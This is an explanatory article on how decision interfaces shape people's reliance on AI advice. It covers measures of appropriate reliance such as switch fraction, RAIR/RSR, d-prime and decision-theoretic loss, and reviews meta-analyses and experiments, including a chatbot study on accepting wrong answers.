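# How interfaces shape human reliance on AI advice, and why capability is measured more than reliance

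## What does it mean to rely on an AI output appropriately?

People increasingly see an AI output before they make a decision. For example, a doctor reading a chest X-ray may use software that labels the image "pneumonia" before she writes her report. She can accept, change or reject the label, and the patient's treatment depends on her choice. AI advice is any output that a person can accept, change or reject before deciding, whether a label, a number, a written answer or a proposed action. Reliance means adopting that advice.

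Since the label is right or wrong, and the doctor accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | The doctor accepts the label | The doctor rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | Appropriate: she uses good advice | Underreliance |
| The label is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate: she catches the error |

Appropriate reliance therefore means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a 2025 talk on lessons from human-computer interaction research, Liao uses the same table and notes that it assumes someone knows which output was correct and that people adopt an output either whole or not at all. Both assumptions hold fairly well for an X-ray label when the diagnosis is later confirmed. They don't hold for a chatbot's draft of a cover letter, because a person can keep half of it, and employers and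 applicants may disagree about what makes it good.

One correct outcome is weak evidence of good judgment. If the software is right on 95% of images, a doctor who accepts every label without looking at the X-ray will have her reliance classed as "appropriate" 95% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, therefore adopts a more demanding definition from earlier work, which is people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". The doctor who accepts every label has high adherence, meaning that her final decisions usually match the advice, but she does nothing to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

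Her behaviour also depends on the decision interface, which is everything between the AI output and the decision. This covers what the screen shows, when and in what form it appears, and what the person must do with it. For example, the same label from the same model can appear as a coloured box as soon as she opens the image, or only after she has typed in her own reading. The model is equally accurate in both versions, but more of its errors may reach the patient in one than in the other.

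### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain why researchers cannot infer how much people rely on a system from how much they say they trust it. They define trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because she has no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

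The gap opens in the other direction too. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, mention saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do as influences on reliance besides trust. A small model that Liao presents makes the effect of effort easy to see. Let $P_m$ be the person's estimate of the chance that the model is right, $P_h$ her estimate of the chance that she is right herself, $R$ the reward for a correct decision and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. The expected payoffs are

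$$EU(\text{rely}) = P_m R - (1-P_m)L, \qquad EU(\text{not rely}) = P_h R - (1-P_h)L.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $(P_m - P_h)(R + L)$, so she should rely on the model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is, whatever the stakes. The stakes matter once we include the effort of working out her own answer, $c$, which Liao's formula leaves out. She then gains by deciding for herself only if $(P_h - P_m)(R+L)$ exceeds $c$. When the stakes are low, a person can sensibly follow advice that she considers worse than her own judgment. This fits a pattern that Raees and Papangelis report, in which people overrely less when a correct answer matters a great deal to them, as with an email to the boss, than when it matters little, as with judging the sentiment of a tweet.

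In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about explanations from human experts and from AI, and heard something similar. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's competence but used it anyway, because it was always available and nobody was watching. One student who called it terrible at maths added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, and the researchers did not observe the habits the students described.

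The preprint *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour. People who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This accounts for about 18% of the variation between participants, so a trust score helps predict behaviour but is a poor substitute for observing it. Participants with lower trust also made somewhat more use of the underlying evidence, and one said they checked the system's claims because they distrusted it. Someone who distrusts an AI can still rely on it fully and appropriately if they check its answer before accepting it.

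Much of the literature nevertheless conflates trust with reliance. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies and notes that most do not explicitly separate the two. An interface that raises trust scores in such a study may not have improved any decisions.

### Origins in the study of automation

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from flight decks, where machines had taken over routine control and a human operator was left to watch them and step in when something went wrong. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills also decay, so an operator who has only monitored for years may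 be out of practice when the controller fails.

Her more basic objection is that the company installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its work. If human judgment is not good enough to make the decisions, the operator has no obvious basis for accepting one of the controller's decisions and refusing another. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A doctor who supervises software more accurate than herself faces a milder version of this problem. She has minutes where a plant operator may have seconds, she can look at the image herself, and she may know things about the patient that the software does not.

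In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for the two ways reliance fails. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so the alarm keeps sounding when there is no danger and operators stop heeding it. They use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result. A poor decision interface would often count as abuse.

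Lee and See give examples of both failures. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the machines' potential benefits. Lee and See's remedy is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse.

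Psychologists have studied the same failures as tendencies of judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to refuse advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Experiments have also found the opposite, algorithm appreciation. Pal and colleagues point out that the same person may show aversion in one setting and uncritical acceptance in another, so neither label predicts what our doctor will do with the next X-ray.

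### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose the hospital tells the doctor that the software is right 80% of the time, and she believes it. Her trust matches the system's average accuracy, but she still does not know which fifth of its labels to reject.

If an AI labels 100 images and gets 80 right, a user who accepts every label also gets 80 right. Suppose each image has only two possible readings, so that rejecting a label means choosing the other reading. If she tries to match the AI's accuracy by accepting 80 labels at random, she will on average accept 64 of the 80 right labels and reject only 4 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives her 68 correct images. Rejecting labels at random therefore leaves her worse off than accepting them all, even though she rejects them at the AI's true error rate. To do better than 80, she needs some way to tell which labels are more likely to be wrong.

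Liao's model shows where such information could come from. The hospital's figure fixes $P_m$ at 0.8 for every image, but $P_h$ varies because the doctor finds some images easier than others. She can overrule the software whenever she is more than 80% sure of a different reading, so even an average is useful to an expert. But she has only her own knowledge to tell the software's right labels from its wrong ones, and on the images that puzzle her she will accept every label, right or wrong. Those may well be the images for which she wanted help. To calibrate her reliance case by case, she would have to match it to the likely correctness of each output, which requires some signal about that output as well as her own knowledge.

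Lee and See had already argued that trust needs resolution and specificity as well as calibration, which matches overall trust to overall capability. Trust has resolution when large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. It has functional specificity when it distinguishes between parts or modes of a system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A doctor with this kind of specific trust might rely on the software for pneumonia but not for hairline fractures, and rely on it less than usual when the image is blurred.

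Experiments show that people's willingness to follow AI advice can easily change without any change in how well they tell right advice from wrong. Liao cites 2023 work by He and colleagues in which telling people a system's accuracy did not help them distinguish its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. The preprint *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time with one interface and 77.4% with another, but they overrode wrong advice less often with the second, 35.4% of the time compared with 43.8%. They were more willing to follow the AI in general with the second interface, but no better at telling when to follow it.

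Combining all appropriate decisions into one total hides this. On those figures, the share of appropriate decisions rises from about 62% of trials to about 67%, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. A designer who looked only at the total would see an improvement, and would be correct that accuracy rose in that experiment. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same two changes would have almost cancelled out.

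### The judge-advisor experiment

To find out whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Most studies in the field use the judge-advisor system, a design from older research on advice between people, with the participant as the judge and the AI as the advisor. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. The participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rates her own confidence. She then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation and makes a second prediction, which may match the first. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses the same sequence for personal finance, with four or five options per scenario.

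The doctor's first answer matters because agreement alone is weak evidence that she relied on the software. If she had already concluded that the patient has pneumonia, her final report will match the software's label even if she ignored it. The informative trials are those in which only one of the two, her first answer or the advice, is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these trials into four outcomes. When she starts out wrong and the advice is right, she can switch to the correct answer or keep her wrong one. When she starts out right and the advice is wrong, she can keep her answer or change it to a wrong one. Researchers build several measures of reliance from the counts of these outcomes.

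In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Requiring them to answer first is itself an interface feature that makes people think. Many people who use AI outside the laboratory see its answer first, or ask for it precisely to avoid working out their own. For example, if a doctor's software marks an image as it opens, these experiments may overstate how independently she will judge it.

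The preprint *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to conversation. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, before answering again. In the first experiments, the advisor was a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never over the first four conversations, and the fifth tested the effect of this record.

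When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% for the assistant that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. These assistants should be the easiest to judge, because anyone who knows their average accuracy knows whether each answer is right. Yet participants learned to tell them apart only when they were given the correct answers, and the researchers warn that such feedback may not be available in many domains.

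## How is appropriate reliance measured?

A judge-advisor trial gives the researcher a person's first answer, the AI's advice, the person's final answer and, in most experiments, the correct answer. Measures of reliance differ in which of these they compare, so the same interface can look helpful on one measure and harmful on another.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement fraction compares only the advice and the final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how an inflated view of one's own competence affects reliance, gives it as

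$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the advice}}{\text{all decisions}}.$$

Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays, each with two possible readings, and her final report matches the software's label on 85 of them. Her first reading already matched it on 80 of those, so the software can have changed only five of her answers.

The switch fraction leaves out the cases where she agreed from the start:

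$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to match the advice}}{\text{decisions where the first answer and the advice differed}}.$$

The doctor disagreed with the label on 20 images and switched on five, so her switch fraction is 25%. This measure is much closer to reliance, although a second look at the X-ray alone might have changed her mind on some of the five. Its main weakness is that the formula does not include the correct answer. If the software was wrong on all five images, she replaced five correct readings with wrong ones, and her switch fraction is still 25%.

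When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}.$$

If the doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days, the software predicts 10 and she settles on 7, the weight is 3/6, or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. (Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would give 2 here.) The weight is 0.5 whether the patient goes home after 4 days or after 10, so, like the switch fraction, it doesn't take into account whether the advice was right. It is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Because the formula uses absolute distances, a doctor who moves away from the advice, from 4 days to 1, also gets 0.5.

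### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios that take the correct answer into account. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out, they use only the trials in which either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the trials where the AI is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) those where the person is:

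$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the software was right on 12 of the 20 images where it disagreed with the doctor, and she was right on the other 8. She switched to the software's label on five images, and it was right on four of those. She therefore accepted only 4 of the 12 correct labels, a RAIR of 0.33, but rejected 7 of the 8 wrong ones, an RSR of 0.88.

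Neither ratio is very informative without the other. A doctor who always follows the software has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never follows it has the reverse. An interface that simply makes people more compliant will raise the RAIR and lower the RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, people who saw explanations that included similar examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A researcher who published only the RAIR would have reported that examples help. The estimates of both differences are imprecise, with intervals running from about 1% to 25% or more.

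*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows how far relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) can differ. In the experiment, 46 people without medical training diagnosed common cold, influenza or dengue from lists of symptoms, with help from two machine-learning models. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so that it predicted dengue too often. They chose the trials so that each model was right on 30 out of 60. With the balanced model, mean RAIR was 0.55 and mean RSR was 0.58. With the dengue-heavy model, mean RAIR fell to 0.12 and mean RSR rose to 0.75.

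Measuring only overreliance would have favored the biased model, because participants resisted more of its errors. But they also rejected most of its correct advice when their own first answer was wrong. Participants knew that dengue is very rare in Europe, and the researchers suggest that people who notice a systematic bias may stop relying on an AI altogether. The two models were equally accurate on the trials participants saw but made different errors, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in reliance.

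The same experiment suggests a weakness in the ratios. Over the 60 trials with the dengue-heavy model, participants chose dengue increasingly often in their first answers, before they had seen any advice on the case. This analysis was exploratory, but if it is right, the AI had already influenced those first answers. RAIR and RSR assume the first answer is what the person would have thought without the AI, so they miss any influence that carries over from one case to the next. The ratios can also be based on very few trials. For an expert whose first answers are rarely wrong, RAIR may depend on two or three cases.

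Schemmer and colleagues count any pair of values for the two ratios as appropriate if it lets the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions.

### One doctor, three overreliance rates

Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 follow Schemmer and colleagues. Another 10 take the "traditional" view, which compares the advice with the final answer and ignores the person's first answer. The remaining two take a "dominance" view, which classes every combination of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. If the doctor and the software both had the right reading and she then changed hers to a wrong one, the change is detrimental under the dominance view, but RAIR and RSR exclude the case.

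These choices greatly change the results. Suppose that both our doctor and the software were wrong on six of the 80 images where they agreed from the start. The software was then wrong on 14 images in total, and her final report matched the wrong label on seven of them. On the traditional view, her overreliance rate is 7 of 14, or 50%. If we count only the images that she first read correctly and the software got wrong, she switched to the wrong label on one of eight, or 12.5%. The appendix to the review divides that one case by all 20 disagreements, which gives 5%. A paper could report any of these figures as "overreliance", so readers cannot compare rates between studies without checking the denominators.

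### Final accuracy and discrimination

The most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 studies, is the share of final decisions that are correct. With the software's advice, the doctor gets 85 readings right, compared with 82 on her own and 86 for the software alone. This measure matters most to her patients. When there are only two possible answers, it is also the total share of appropriate decisions, because she can be right only by accepting a correct label or rejecting a wrong one.

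Final accuracy can rise because people accept more of an AI's advice, even if they are no better at judging it. Suppose the AI is right in 75% of cases. With interface A, people accept 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With interface B, they accept 82% of the right advice and 55% of the wrong advice.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Appropriate reliance | d-prime |
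|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 70% | 40% | 67.5% | 0.78 |
| Interface B | 82% | 55% | 72.8% | 0.79 |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | not defined |

Appropriate reliance is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 60% = 67.5% for A, and 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 45% = 72.75% for B. B appears to be better by about five points, but people using it catch fewer of the AI's errors. They would have scored even higher, at 75%, by accepting all of the AI's advice without checking it.

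The last column measures discrimination, which is how well people separate right advice from wrong. D-prime comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. Imagine that each piece of advice strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that she accepts it when its plausibility passes some threshold. Right advice tends to seem more plausible than wrong advice, but the two overlap. D-prime is the distance between their average plausibilities, in standard deviations:

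$$d' = z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d-prime of 0, and someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d-prime of about 2. For interface A, $d' = 0.524 - (-0.253) \approx 0.78$, and for B, $d' = 0.915 - 0.126 \approx 0.79$. B lowered people's threshold for accepting advice and left their ability to judge it almost unchanged.

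If the plausibility of right and wrong advice follows normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, a person with a d-prime of 0.79 does best with a threshold at which she accepts about 96% of right advice and 84% of wrong advice. She then makes about 76% of decisions correctly, barely more than if she accepted everything. To do much better, she would need to distinguish right advice from wrong more accurately.

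D-prime can also be high when a person ignores the advice. Someone who never looks at it, and is right 70% of the time on her own, will match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Her d-prime is 1.05, higher than with either interface. A high d-prime therefore shows that a person's final decisions separate right advice from wrong, but researchers also need her answers from before she saw the advice to tell whether the AI influenced those decisions.

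### Separating how much people rely from how well

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain in general terms why accuracy can mislead. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy and $A$ the share of its advice that people accept. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, their expected accuracy on two-option decisions is

$$A\,p + (1-A)(1-p).$$

For people who can't tell the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice, accuracy rises with adherence ($A$) whenever the AI is better than chance. If the AI is right 75% of the time, each extra 10 points of adherence adds 5 points of accuracy. In the example, adherence rises from 62.5% with interface A to about 75% with interface B. For these people, that increase alone would add about 6 points of accuracy, slightly more than the 5 that B gains.

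Adherence also limits what discrimination can achieve. If the AI is right on 70% of cases and people accept 70% of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they accept. Accepting advice at random would give them 58%. When an AI is very accurate, people who reject too much of its advice cannot outperform it, however well they choose. For example, they can only outperform an AI that is right 90% of the time if they accept more than 80% of its advice.

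Schoeffer and colleagues therefore propose reporting a second number, $Q$, alongside adherence. $Q$ measures where people's accuracy falls within the attainable range, from 0 for the worst possible choice of cases in which to follow the AI to 1 for the best. In one of their hypothetical examples, two interventions both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first cuts adherence from 50% to 30%, and people accept the AI's advice only when it is right ($Q = 1$). The second raises adherence to 90%, and people are wrong every time they override the AI ($Q = 0$). The two interventions would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

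$Q$ can still mislead when adherence differs between interfaces. Interface B looks clearly worse than A on $Q$, at 0.45 against 0.60, even though their d-prime is equal. But a person who accepted advice at random would have a $Q$ of about 0.38 at A's level of adherence and 0.25 at B's. The two interfaces exceed these baselines by similar amounts, about 0.22 for A and 0.20 for B.

### The used-car experiment

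The pattern in the worked example also appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or overpriced. They saw photographs, technical specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers had asked the model for three verdicts on each car, one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from both together. They then selected listings so that the combined verdict was right, according to three automotive experts, on exactly 75% of them.

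Each participant used one of four interfaces for 16 listings. The simplest showed only the combined verdict. The others added the separate verdicts, a short explanation, or both. The d-prime values below are calculated from the published rates.

| Interface | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Appropriate reliance | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
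| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| With explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

The researchers conclude that the four groups' results differed almost exactly as they would have if the groups had varied only in how often they agreed with the AI. D-prime was low in all four groups. It was slightly higher with the richest interface, but each group made only 240 decisions about wrong advice, so differences this small could easily be chance. All four groups scored below the 75% accuracy they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

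When the separate verdicts matched, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have treated the match as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts matched than when they conflicted. Showing conflicting verdicts, which might have served as a warning, left acceptance almost unchanged.

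Showing separate verdicts had no statistically significant overall effect, while explanations had a narrowly significant one. Participants saw the advice together with the listing, without first giving their own answer, so the experiment measures adherence and cannot show how many of the accepted verdicts people would have reached without the advice. The choice of model probably matters less here than in most studies, because the researchers fixed its accuracy.

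### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

All the measures so far treat accepting wrong advice as a mistake, even when nobody could have known it was wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this leads to contradictions. A person who does better with AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, would seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who count that person's errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance. With Interface B, for example, people accepted wrong advice in 13.8% of all decisions and rejected right advice in 13.5%, so overreliance was slightly more common, even though they would have scored higher by accepting everything.

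Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the AI's recommendation differs from her own:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final decision} = \text{AI's recommendation} \mid \text{AI and person differ}].$$

One way to measure a person's reliance is to compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, hers and the AI's, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better one. The ideal decision-maker's expected score is the rational benchmark, $R$. The rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. The appropriate level of reliance is the rate at which the ideal decision-maker sides with the AI. A person overrelies if she sides with the AI more often than that, and underrelies if she does so less often.

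Suppose the doctor and the software disagree on 100 images. The software is right on 90% of the 60 sharp images but only 40% of the 40 blurred ones. Always siding with the software gives 54 + 16 = 70 correct readings, which is the baseline. The ideal doctor would side with the software on the sharp images and with herself on the blurred ones, and get 54 + 24 = 78. The real doctor sides with the software on 80 images, 50 sharp and 30 blurred, and gets 64.

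To find out where she lost the 14 readings, Guo and colleagues add a third score, $R^m$, which is the best result possible at her own rate of reliance. If she had chosen her 80 images perfectly, she would have sided with the software on all the sharp ones and on 20 of the blurred ones, for 74 correct. With $B$ for her actual score, the two losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}.$$

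The doctor loses four readings because she sides with the software too often and ten because she sides with it on the wrong images. Dividing each number by the eight-reading gap between the baseline and the benchmark gives losses of 0.5 and 1.25. Even the ideal doctor is wrong on 22 images, including six sharp ones where she accepts a wrong label. A simple count would class those six as overreliance, although she had good reason to accept the label each time.

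The split matters because the two losses may need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that a person who misjudges how often the AI is right may need to be told its accuracy. If she knows its accuracy but still chooses badly, better incentives, a better display or cognitive forcing (steps that make her think before accepting) may help more. Measuring losses by their effect on the score also gives trivial errors little weight. For example, if the doctor and the software both do no better than chance on some kind of image, it makes no difference whether she follows its advice.

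Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments and report that it identified sources of loss in each that the original interpretations had missed. But using the framework requires people's own answers and enough data to estimate how often the person and the AI are each right on each kind of case. The benchmark also assumes that the ideal decision-maker uses all the available information perfectly. A real doctor may have no way of knowing how much blur affects the software, so part of her discrimination loss may be impossible to remove with any interface.

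### What trust questionnaires can show

Questionnaires are much cheaper, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed combine behavioural measures with ratings of trust, confidence, usefulness or similar impressions. These ratings are a reasonable way to learn whether people are willing to use a system and what puts them off. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust scores agreed with the AI more often and used its explanations somewhat more, although the scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how much they used the explanations. But people who agree more often may be accepting more right advice, more wrong advice or both, so a higher trust score does not show that their reliance is more appropriate.

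A single trust rating at the end of a session cannot show whether a person's trust was calibrated case by case. Suppose two people each judge 16 pieces of advice, 12 of them right, and both rate their trust at five out of seven. One may have accepted the 12 right pieces and rejected the other four, while the other accepted 12 at random. Researchers could instead ask for a rating after every piece of advice and check whether right advice scores higher than wrong advice. They would still need to check the decisions to see whether people acted on the difference.

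## How well do people use AI advice, and where do they go wrong?

Few experiments report how well people tell right advice from wrong, but hundreds report how well people perform with and without AI. An AI augments a person if she does better with it than alone. The two achieve synergy if they do better together than either does alone. The doctor in the previous section read 82 of 100 X-rays correctly by herself and 85 with the software, so it augmented her. The software alone read 86 correctly, so there was no synergy.

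### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not use generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint from October 2026, is a meta-analysis of experiments on generative AI alone. For this one, AI agents found the experiments and extracted the results, and they will update the estimates as new studies appear.

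| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 results | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 results |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 results | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 results |

The figures are values of Hedges' g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores vary:

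$$g = J \times \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where $J$ is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for a tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 is a gain of about 5 points. The average doctor with AI would then outscore about 70% of doctors working alone. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine experiments that measured accuracy with others that measured speed or quality, but it doesn't make a faster email as valuable as a better diagnosis.

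On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing, although the same team ran both with the same statistical model. The comparison with the better of the two may be slightly too pessimistic, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, which one scores higher in a given experiment depends on chance, and the researchers use that partly lucky score as the baseline.

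Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured how well the AI performed alone. The others can show that people did better with AI's help, but not whether they did better than the AI would have on its own.

The results behind these averages also varied widely between experiments. $I^2$, which estimates the share of variation between results that goes beyond chance, was above 90% for every figure in the table, so a hospital can't assume that its own doctors would gain close to 0.53.

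The 2024 analysis found that synergy depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the AI was better alone, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). We would expect this if people follow a stronger AI most of the time and override it more or less at random. When the person was better alone, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Mixing their answers at random can't produce that result, because the mixture would perform somewhere between the two.

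Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. By the formula in the previous section, people who could not judge the AI's advice at all would also reach 69% if they followed it on about 91% of reviews. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

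The type of task also mattered. Experiments where people chose between fixed options showed a loss (−0.27), while those where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. About 85% of the results came from tasks with fixed options, so the overall loss mostly describes decisions like our doctor's.

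In the 2026 analysis, people again gained more from an AI that outperformed them, mostly in decision tasks. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Studies that showed people explanations reported more augmentation, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. An explanation could raise augmentation just by persuading people to follow a stronger AI more often. These comparisons are between experiments that differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so they treat the results as ideas to test.

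Automating a meta-analysis can introduce errors. An agent that mistakes a standard error for a standard deviation in a group of 100 people would make the effect look ten times larger. An agent that misses that lower scores are better, as with completion times, would report a gain as a loss. To look for such mistakes, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI model from another company recheck 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. But a sample of 30 papers could contain no errors even if as many as one paper in ten had them, and two AI models may misread a paper in the same way. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

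Small experiments in the 2026 analysis tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for estimating how many studies were missing found none. Excluding experiments with unusual results reduced augmentation to 0.45 and the synergy loss to −0.20, so neither conclusion depends on a few extreme studies.

### Accepting wrong answers

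Pooled scores don't show which mistakes people make. The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied this by controlling when a chatbot was right. It used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, at random, with a short justification.

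In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. They followed 92.7% of the right answers it gave them and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. Both scores include questions on which they didn't consult it.

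The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway and participants did not record an answer before asking the chatbot. Some may also have shown correlation neglect, taking the chatbot's agreement with their intuition as confirmation even though both came from the same tempting mistake. The 14-point drop in accuracy compared with people without a chatbot is better evidence of harm.

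Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the experiment doesn't show how much people thought about the answers before adopting them. Some may have read the justification carefully and found it convincing.

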